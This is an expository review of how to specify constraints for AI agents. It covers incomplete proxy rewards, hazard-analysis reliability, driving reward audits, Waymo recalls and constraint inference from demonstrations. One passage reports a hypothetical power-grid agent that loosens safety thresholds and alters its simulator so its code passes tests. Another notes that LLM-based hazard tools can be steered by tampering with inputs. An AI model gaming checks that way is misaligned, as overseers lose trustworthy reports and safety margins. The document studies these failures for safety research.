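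The hospital door raises the same issue. Suppose the robot must close the door within a minute of opening it. If it makes 80 deliveries in a shift and opens the door for a minute each time, it follows the rule but leaves the door open for 80 minutes in total. A limit on the total would prevent that. But 80 one-minute openings and one 80-minute opening have the same total, although the ventilation has time to recover only when the openings are short. To limit both the length of each opening and the total, the robot has to remember how long the door has been open this time and during the shift.

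### Listing what is allowed

A list of prohibitions lets the robot make any change that nobody thought to forbid, while an allowlist lets it make only changes that somebody has approved.

Suppose an allowlist lets the hospital robot change its own position, its battery charge and the location of the parcels. The robot may also open a door, as long as it closes the door within a minute. Propping the door open isn't on the list, so the robot can't do it, even if the designers knew nothing about air pressure. The main attraction of an allowlist is that it can exclude harms nobody foresaw.

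A list of permitted changes also excludes harmless and useful changes that aren't on it. The robot can't push an empty trolley out of its way, pick up a dropped glove or hold the door for a nurse with a bed. The designers can approve these actions later, but they have to judge that each one is harmless. If they let the robot move trolleys, they may not foresee that one of them will hold a patient's oxygen supply. An entry that is too broad can therefore permit unforeseen harms.

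An allowlist also needs a list of properties to apply to. Everything the robot does changes something. Its wheels wear the floor, its motors warm the corridor and its movement stirs the air. If the allowlist applied to every physical property, the robot couldn't move, so engineers have to choose which properties to include.

Fodor made this point about the law of inertia with an invented property. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Most people would agree that being a fridgeon should not count, but the claim that an action leaves most things unchanged depends on which properties we count.

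An allowlist protects only the properties that engineers have chosen to monitor. If the robot records the position of every door, the rule catches the open door. If it records only its own position, its parcels and its collisions, it detects no forbidden change when the pressure falls. The designers no longer need to list every harm, but they must monitor something that each harm would alter. This is often easier, since a record of door positions could help guard against infections, fires, noise and theft. It is easiest in software, as in the office tasks, which have complete logs.

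Things in a hospital also change without the robot's involvement. If the rule forbade every unlisted change regardless of its cause, the robot would have a reason to stop nurses from moving beds. To avoid this, engineers need a way to tell which changes the robot caused, and they have the same difficulty with penalties on impact.

### What happens to a good that nobody listed

Even if a list leaves out some kind of damage, the robot won't necessarily cause it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which maximizing an incomplete reward does lead to harm.

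In their model, a state of the world is a set of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each number measures one attribute of the world, and people's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where the cost function $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take. The robot receives a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

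By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its floor. To see why, suppose an unmentioned attribute were above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The same limit can be applied to the hospital robot example. Suppose the four attributes are deliveries, punctuality, clear corridors and containment of infections. No score can fall below zero, and the true value is the sum of all four. The hospital starts with scores of 3, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 16, and the robot's reward is the sum of the scores for deliveries and punctuality.

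| Goods that the robot must keep at their starting level | Deliveries | Punctuality | Clear corridors | Containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot arrives | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Clear corridors | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Clear corridors and containment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

With no constraints, the robot puts its whole budget of 100 units into deliveries and punctuality, and each reaches $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The hospital ends up worse off than before. If the robot has to keep the corridors clear, that takes 25 units, and the other 75 again go to deliveries and punctuality. The total rises to 17.2, which is better than having no robot.

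But containment still falls to zero. The argument behind Theorem 1 applies to any good that appears in neither the reward nor the constraints. A rule about corridors doesn't stop the robot from giving up containment for faster deliveries. A partial list can therefore make the hospital better off overall while leaving the unlisted good as exposed as before.

A constraint can even move the damage to something it doesn't protect. Suppose the hospital stops the robot once deliveries and punctuality have each reached 6, which uses 72 units of the budget. If the robot takes the resources equally from corridors and containment, both end up at about 3.7, and the total is 19.5. If it must keep the corridors at 5, containment takes the whole loss and drops to 1.7, and the total is 18.7.

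### How bad the loss can get

Whether an unlisted good at its floor is a disaster depends on how low the floor is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization $u$-costly if maximizing the proxy is guaranteed to bring people's utility down to $u$ or below. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimization is $u$-costly for every $u$, however low, and every incomplete proxy, provided that the floor of an unlisted good is low enough.

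The condition is that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact for every $u$. In this model, that means that anyone who moves far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, together with some technical assumptions. Roughly, the more there is of a good, the less utility people gain by spending further resources on it, and the gain eventually approaches zero.

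Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, shows the role of the floor with a smaller example. There are two goods, $x$ and $y$, with the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and a true value of $x + y$. The robot's reward includes only $x$, so it maximizes $x$ alone. If the floor for $y$ is zero, the robot stops at $x = 4.25$, and the true value is 4.25. If the floor is −10, the robot lowers $y$ to −10 to gain another 0.07 of $x$, and the true value falls to −5.7.

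The example also shows that the harm depends on where the world starts. Even with a floor of zero, maximizing $x$ makes things worse if the world starts at $x = y = 3$, with a true value of 6, but it raises the value from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at $x = y = 2$. Neth therefore objects that the theorem only shows that maximizing a proxy would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. He adds that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

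He suggests a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some unmentioned good starts above its floor and every possible state in which that good is at its floor is worse than the starting state. Fully maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition would hold for the hospital if no number of extra deliveries could make up for a complete loss of containment.

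Actual Balance isn't necessary for harm, though. In the example with four goods, the other three could add up to 17.3 with containment at zero, which is more than the original total of 16, so the condition fails. The unconstrained robot still reduced the total to 14.1.

The model also assumes scarcity, with every good competing for the same budget, so the robot always gains by sacrificing the goods it ignores. The isolation door fits this assumption because closing it takes time. But many things in a hospital, such as the pictures on the walls, don't get in the way of deliveries, so the robot has no incentive to damage them. Engineers looking for missing constraints could start with whatever the robot can give up to save time or energy.

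These theorems describe where optimization ends but, as Neth points out, not how quickly it gets there. A robot with limited abilities may stop long before an unlisted good falls to its minimum, which is one reason to limit optimization itself.

### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a positive result. Let $s_J$ be the attributes in the proxy and $s_K$ the others, which start at $s_K^{(0)}$. Proposition 2 uses the proxy

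$$\tilde{U}(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^{(0)}),$$

which is people's true utility with the unmentioned attributes set to their starting values. If the robot keeps those attributes at these values, then $U(s) = \tilde{U}(s_J)$, and every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The proof simply substitutes one expression into the other.

This is what happened in the last row of the table, where the robot had to preserve both clear corridors and containment. The total of 20 is also the highest that the budget allows, but only because the two protected goods started at their ideal levels. If the scores had started at 3, 3, 1 and 1, preserving the last two would have raised the total from 8 to just 16, because keeping everything else fixed prevents the robot from improving it as well as from making it worse.

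The proposition doesn't require a list of harms, but the robot has to preserve attributes that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Neth adds that people often use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, so they may have no way to check that what they can't measure has stayed the same. Engineers who build impact penalties try to approximate preserving these attributes by discouraging changes to the world in general.

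### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy estimate how much information designers must provide to make a reward safe for a highly capable agent. They measure this information in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to convey it. In their model, the agent knows its environment, and an outcome is a complete course of events. The true reward $r^*$ scores each outcome between −1 and 1, and the designers fix the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ in advance.

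Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the mutual information $I(r^*; \hat{r})$, which measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{q} + (1 - V)\log_2 \frac{1 - V}{1 - q}\right].$$

The safety threshold $V$ is the lowest average true reward that the designers will accept. The uninformed level $q$ is the highest average true reward that the agent could produce by maximizing a reward function unrelated to the designers' wishes, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability $p$ is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance.

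Suppose that $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million. The part in brackets is

$$0.5 \log_2 50 + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33.$$

Dividing by $p$ gives about 2.3 million bits.

Dividing by $p$ accounts for the designers' uncertainty about which outcomes will be possible in the agent's environment. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent has to go through about a million of them, on average, to find one it can bring about, so the proxy must contain information about roughly a million outcomes.

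The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of around 50,000 words, which designers could write. The bound becomes prohibitive only if outcomes are much harder to attain or safe ones are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent for which an outcome includes all future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

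The bound also applies to lists of forbidden outcomes, because designers can express such a list in the reward by giving those outcomes a very low score. It doesn't cover rules that apply to an action regardless of its outcome.

### Does one harm reveal anything about another?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is terrible would reveal nothing about any other. But people tend to judge similar outcomes similarly. Someone who objects to a robot hitting a visitor at noon will also object to it hitting one a minute later, and this similarity allows one rule to cover countless outcomes. The assumption therefore excludes the main advantage of a well-written constraint.

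Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem for grouped outcomes. All outcomes within a group have the same true reward, but the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in the most attainable group.

They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and that similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible. A group is then exactly as attainable as each of its members, so $p$ remains tiny.

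The second supposition is doubtful for the hospital robot. There are countless shifts in which it delivers the parcels, hits nobody and keeps the isolation room closed, differing in details such as where each visitor stood. The robot has almost no chance of producing any particular one, but a capable robot could produce some shift of this kind in nearly every hospital. If the chance of that were 0.9, the formula would require only 2.6 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe reward is hard to write, though this wouldn't prove that it is easy.

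But all the shifts in the group would need to have the same true reward. A shift can match the description and still spread an infection by a route nobody has considered. The designers then have to divide the group further, using a concept they don't have. How much information they need therefore depends on whether a few known concepts are enough to sort good outcomes from bad ones, which the theorem can't settle.

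Marklund and colleagues concede that once designers identify a particular failure, they can usually patch the reward to exclude it. They describe an agent that maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. Engineers could forbid either trick in a sentence, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the space of possible failures is "too large to enumerate and exclude in advance."

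*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a way to test how much a system can learn about some requirements from others. It represents the intended behaviour as a family of proxies, each with its own data and threshold for acceptable performance, and checks whether a learner that sees some of the proxies also meets the rest. Hospital engineers could train the robot with rules about speed and collisions, withhold the rule about closing doors, and check whether it closes them anyway. A good result would be encouraging, but the same people wrote all the rules, so the withheld one probably resembles the others more closely than an unforeseen harm would.

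### When every good is on the list

Neth observes that a proxy reward might include every good but weigh them incorrectly. Cross and colleagues call such a reward a tradeoff proxy, which increases with every attribute people care about but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. They study this case using a model based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Suppose the set of possible states is bounded, and take any level of value $\eta$ below the best possible one. There is a tradeoff proxy that guarantees enough optimization will bring people's value down to $\eta$ or lower if and only if the frontier includes a state that people value at $\eta$ or lower.

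For example, a restaurant's program may be rewarded for both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy cheap ingredients for many meals or better ingredients for fewer. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some reward that increases with both attributes is highest there.

In the hospital example, the worst point on the frontier has a score of 10 for one good and zero for the rest, for a total of 10. That is lower than the 14.1 the robot produced when its reward ignored two goods. Less extreme errors do less damage. If the reward counts deliveries and punctuality twice as heavily as it should, the total is 19.0, close to the best possible 20. If it counts deliveries ten times too heavily, the total is 12.8.

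Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The worst possible outcome also requires an unusual set of possible states, including one that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other state. And a tradeoff proxy at least pushes the agent towards the frontier, where it isn't wasting resources.

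Hard constraints suit this problem well. If the robot has to keep the four goods at or above their starting levels of 3, 3, 5 and 5, every state it may choose is at least as good as the start, because people's utility increases with each good. This holds however badly the reward weighs the goods. With the tenfold error, the total becomes 19.4 instead of 12.8. The designers don't need to know the right weights, but they must name every good and be able to measure it.

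Such minimum levels leave the robot less room as the hospital improves. If the four goods were each at 5, requiring the robot to keep them there would use the entire budget and prevent any change. Minimum levels of 4 would allow some trade-offs while guaranteeing a total of at least 16, but the designers would have to decide how much of each good they were willing to risk.

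## How complete are the lists that engineers write?

Minimum levels protect only the goods that designers name, so the completeness of a list depends on how much they can foresee. Safety engineers have formal methods for finding hazards in advance, and a few researchers have tested these methods by having two teams analyse the same system separately.

### Methods for finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team breaks a process or machine into steps, asks how each step could fail, and records the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which helps the team decide which failures to deal with first.

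A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses guide words to prompt ideas. The team takes a quantity such as flow and asks what would happen if there were no flow, less flow or reverse flow.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the losses that people want to avoid. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how analysts work from these losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that prevent those actions. The method can find accidents in which every component works as designed.

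An FMEA of the hospital robot's deliveries could easily miss the propped door, because no step of the delivery fails. A HAZOP team would probably find it if they included airflow among the quantities they examined, since they would then ask about reverse flow. An STPA team that thought of infection could start with a visitor catching tuberculosis in the corridor and work back to the robot holding the door open.

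### Two teams, one system

In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) tested failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) by having two teams in a British hospital setting analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard's summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Together the teams found about 83 different failures, so each missed roughly 40% of the combined list. They also disagreed about which five failures were the most serious.

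In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) controlled for some of the differences between teams. They ran two workshops on a London service for patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and diagram of the work. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used a quicker what-if technique with guide words and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list matched any on the other.

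The groups used different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people. The researchers also had to judge what counted as a match, and at first they agreed only moderately. For example, one list mentioned patients' transport needs, while the other mentioned special physical or mental requirements. They eventually called this a partial match.

Teams can agree more than this. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) describes two teams of pharmacists who analysed how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and the paper reports that 69 of these 90 were common to both, counting shared failures once for each team. The merged list contains 42 distinct failures, of which both teams found 24, or 57%, compared with about 20% in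 the British study.

The Sri Lankan teams worked in the same pharmacy, had the same facilitator and had attended the same medication safety workshop. This probably increased the overlap between their lists, but it also made them more likely to overlook the same hazards, which affects any estimate of how many hazards both teams missed that is based on overlap. Despite these similarities, only one team listed the risk of handing out expired medicines.

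### Checking the lists against incidents

The British researchers also checked the teams' lists of antibiotic failures against the hospitals' records, because teams can agree and still have incomplete lists. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), they found 22 relevant incidents over three years. Thirteen (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

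One extra entry for omitted doses would therefore have raised the coverage from 13 incidents to 20. Hospital staff knew that patients sometimes miss doses, because they reported it more often than any other failure with these drugs, but the people who wrote the list did not foresee it. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to the dose might have found it.

The 59% is a rough figure. With only 22 incidents, a standard 95% interval runs from about 39% to 77%, and staff report only some of the errors they notice. The matched incidents also caused little or no harm, although the teams had scored the severity of most of the corresponding failures between five and seven out of ten. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst. Incident reports are useful for finding frequent, mild failures, but a severe failure that happens once in 20 years may not appear in three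 years of records.

More reviewers can help. The researchers also sent the results to 56 colleagues outside the teams. Only three replied, but one pointed out that the teams had overlooked failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age.

A harm can also be listed but still receive too little attention. Suppose one failure scores 3 for severity and 8 for probability, while another scores 8 for severity and 3 for probability. If both score 8 for detectability, each has a risk priority number of 192. If each failure becomes one point more severe, the first number rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the milder failure now takes priority. Shebl and colleagues object to this calculation because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a severity of 4, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

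A thorough analysis takes many hours. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical healthcare FMEA, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. When time is short, people tend to list failures they already see at work. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, a paper on radiotherapy, the limited discussion mainly produced failures that are common in routine practice.

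### Language models as analysts

Language models could greatly reduce the work needed for extra analyses. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that uses language models to carry out parts of an STPA (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*). They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report high accuracy.

Agreement with an existing analysis shows that a model can reproduce what people found, but not that it can find what they missed. A harder test would give a model the description of the antibiotic process and check whether it lists omitted doses, provided that its training data did not include the study. Running several models may not be equivalent to using several independent teams, because models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

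The software also introduces its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds, among other problems, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A tool could also email a report that still contains unresolved errors.

### An audit of driving rewards

Many papers on self-driving cars describe their reward functions, which provides another way to check what designers include. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher score.

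They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function would prefer to leave it parked. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the probability that the trip succeeds. At the break-even point,

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For example, suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns nothing and a crash loses 900 points. Driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of success is 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If the crash happens 5 kilometres into a trip, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To move the break-even point to a million kilometres per crash, the designers would have to raise the penalty to about 10 million points.

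Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where ordinary road safety doesn't apply.

Designers of driving rewards foresaw crashes and included them in the reward, but gave them far too little weight. A hard limit on collisions would avoid that particular mistake.

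Other problems involved what the designers chose to reward. Knox and colleagues list attributes that a driving reward may need to cover, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A reward that ignores passengers' experience can produce harsh acceleration. At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving instead of rewarding good outcomes. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

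All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them. But a reward adjusted this way may suit only the conditions in which the designers tested it.

A later audit, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sorted driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. It found that designers often formulated these categories inadequately and ignored the driving context. Both audits examined published research, so they don't show how carefully companies design cars already on public roads.

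### Three failures on the road

The self-driving company Waymo has filed several recall reports with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that explain how its deployed cars went wrong.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, but they also had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

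The engineers had foreseen the harm and included it in their list. The car misjudged whether it was blocking the bus, and its attempt to get out of the way overrode its reason for stopping. The failure was partly a measurement error, but it also shows that engineers have to check how rules interact, and a list of 50 rules has 1,225 pairs that could conflict.

Waymo changed the software so that staying still for the bus took priority. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions from the fault. The company believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. A district official told School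 Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

At least one later violation had a different cause. The rule depended on accurate information, and a person gave the car wrong information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and asked a remote worker whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

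Talk1370 reports another violation on 25 March. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The count alone can't show that the fix failed, because the period after the update was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the update. To judge the fix, investigators would need to know how often the cars encountered school buses before and after it. But the later violations show that correcting one conflict between rules didn't solve the whole problem.

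A different weakness appeared on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The danger was again known and the car had sensed it, but the software did not respond strongly enough. In the terms used for the hospital robot, the engineers had omitted a necessary rule. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating the cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding on such roads. This could prevent similar incidents, but it did not correct the car's response to water.

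Construction zones led to another recall two months later. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to poor recognition of construction zones, giving other hazards too much priority, or both.

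The April measures evidently did not cover the situation in May. In June, Waymo improved the recognition software, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. The recall report was filed a week after cars resumed freeway driving, which is too early to show whether these changes worked.

Someone had imagined the harm in each of these cases. The South Korean robot vacuum that caught a sleeping woman's hair is a better example of a harm that nobody had imagined.

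### Which failures come to light

These cases are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Austin had cameras on all 519 of its school buses, School Transportation News reports, so it could record violations that another city might miss. Media reports prompted the first federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Existing rules also influence which harms people record. School bus cameras are there to catch cars that pass illegally. A harm that no law mentions produces no citations and may not lead to a recall. Waymo's record therefore can't show that unforeseen harms are rare. More generally, reported incidents prove that the rules have gaps, but they don't show how common those gaps are.

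### Lists that grow with experience

A list arguably doesn't have to be complete from the start. Potts and colleagues note that transport, nuclear power and the military have long used formal hazard analysis. Commercial aviation has become very safe, although its early rules missed many dangers. Investigators study accidents, regulators turn the lessons into new requirements, and airlines apply them to aircraft that have never had the same problem.

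The hospital study offers some support for this approach, since the antibiotic teams would have found their most important missing entry in the incident reports. Self-driving cars can also receive new rules quickly, as the 12-day school-bus update showed. Waymo claims that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios. But cars can have a low crash rate despite serious gaps in their rules if the situations that expose those gaps are uncommon.

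Learning from incidents works only if people notice the harm, trace it to its cause and can tolerate the cases that occur before they add a rule. The school-bus violations met these conditions, because cameras recorded them and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. The hospital door case might not meet them, because a visitor who developed tuberculosis months later would have little reason to suspect a delivery robot. The hospital might then never learn that its list needed another entry.

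Experience can also lose its value when the system changes. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles before August 2025, but those features caused this problem only after the prediction software changed. Better lists are also only part of the reason for aviation's safety record. Airlines rely on trained pilots, backup systems and wide safety margins too, which can prevent an accident even when nobody has foreseen its exact cause.

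## Can a list of constraints be learned or extended automatically?

To add a rule after an accident, someone has to notice the harm and work out what to forbid. Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work in four ways. A program can infer constraints from what skilled people avoid, ask a person which changes are acceptable, learn from complaints about side effects, or draw on the general knowledge in a large AI model. Each approach needs different evidence of a harm before it can add a constraint.

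### Inferring constraints from what people avoid

Suppose the hospital's porters always close the isolation-room door behind them, although propping it open would save time. An observer could guess that they are following a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this guess. It starts with the reward and the behaviour of experts, and looks for constraints under which that behaviour would be the best available. In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, the constraints are given.

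Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a common version. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$, and let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the product of these probabilities over every step of a trajectory $\tau$. Given $n$ demonstrations, the algorithm solves

$$\max_{\phi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Phi(\tau_i)\, e^{r(\tau_i)}}{\int \Phi(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)}\, d\tau},$$

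where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The fraction is the probability of a demonstration if experts tend to choose high-reward trajectories from among the acceptable ones. The integral covers every possible trajectory, including those nobody chose. Ruling out a rewarding trajectory that the experts avoided therefore makes their actual choices more probable.

In the hospital example, an hour of deliveries earns 10 points with the door closed each time and 12 with it propped open. If both were acceptable and there were no other options, the porters would keep closing the door in a given hour with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{12})$, or about 0.12. The probability of their doing so for ten hours would be less than one in a billion. If a constraint ruled out propping the door, that probability would be 1. The algorithm therefore infers the constraint, even though nobody has mentioned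 air pressure.

But the same ten hours fit many other constraints. The porters might be avoiding propped doors everywhere in the hospital, or any door that stays open for more than a minute. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that because different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, researchers look for the smallest such set. Finding it exactly is intractable, so they approximate it.

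A minimal set has gaps wherever the demonstrations provide no evidence of a constraint. The porters never park a trolley against the grille that extracts the room's air, but they would gain nothing by doing so, so the algorithm is unlikely to infer a rule against it. If the robot later finds that waiting beside the grille saves time, no constraint will prevent it from waiting there.

Banning everything the experts didn't do would close such gaps but leave the robot with no acceptable action in an unfamiliar situation. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that the formula above can err in both directions. A single step with $\phi$ near zero makes a whole trajectory look unacceptable, while a step with $\phi = 0.5$ only halves the trajectory's weight, which 0.7 extra points of reward can offset. Their algorithm instead scores individual steps and is designed to keep the estimated value of actions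 in unfamiliar states below that of similar actions the experts took.

### Learning without unsafe examples

Demonstrations contain only acceptable behaviour, so many algorithms also try other actions to find out which are unacceptable. In a hospital, that could mean propping the door open to see whether this is allowed. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the unacceptable examples in simulation instead.

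Their method, CF-KKT, first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then takes short pieces of a demonstration, alters the actions at random and simulates the result. If the altered version would earn more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as a probable violation, because an optimal expert would have chosen it if it had been acceptable. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference holds for a perfect expert and an exact model, and they use it as an approximation in other cases.

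They compared CF-KKT with an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also learns from runs that may break the constraints. In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (their shared area divided by the total area they covered) averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Simulated robots that planned routes with CF-KKT's constraints spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Imperfect steering accounts for some of these violations, because robots that planned with the true map also clipped corners and spent up to 6% of their time in forbidden areas. In five more complex simulated tasks, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE.

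The main experiments assume that the reward is known and that experts maximize it within the constraints. If the reward is misspecified, any care the experts take over something it omits looks like obedience to a constraint. This can be useful, since the porters' concern for containment would be learned as a rule about the door. But if a porter took a longer route to chat with a colleague, the shorter route would look forbidden too.

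An algorithm can infer a constraint from demonstrations only if the demonstrators already avoid the harm when causing it would earn more reward. It would learn nothing about the isolation door from wards that have no isolation rooms, or from porters who routinely wedge the door open. It also cannot find a harm that nobody knows about yet.

### Learning from comparisons

People can also judge recordings of the robot's behaviour, which usually takes less effort than demonstrating the task. In Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, reviewers pick the safer of two runs and mark each run as safe or unsafe. A standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into a learned cost $\hat{C}$ by assuming that a reviewer prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

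$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_1) - \hat{C}(\tau_2)}}.$$

The learned cost is zero at the safety limit, and positive costs are unsafe.

Rankings contain little information about how bad the worst runs are. Suppose a policy runs for four shifts with true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, and the limit on the average cost is 20. The average is 30, so the policy breaks the limit. Subtracting the limit from each cost gives −15, −10, −5 and 70. Learned values of −15, −10, −5 and 10 would put the shifts in the same order and mark the same one as unsafe, but they average −5, so the policy would appear to comply.

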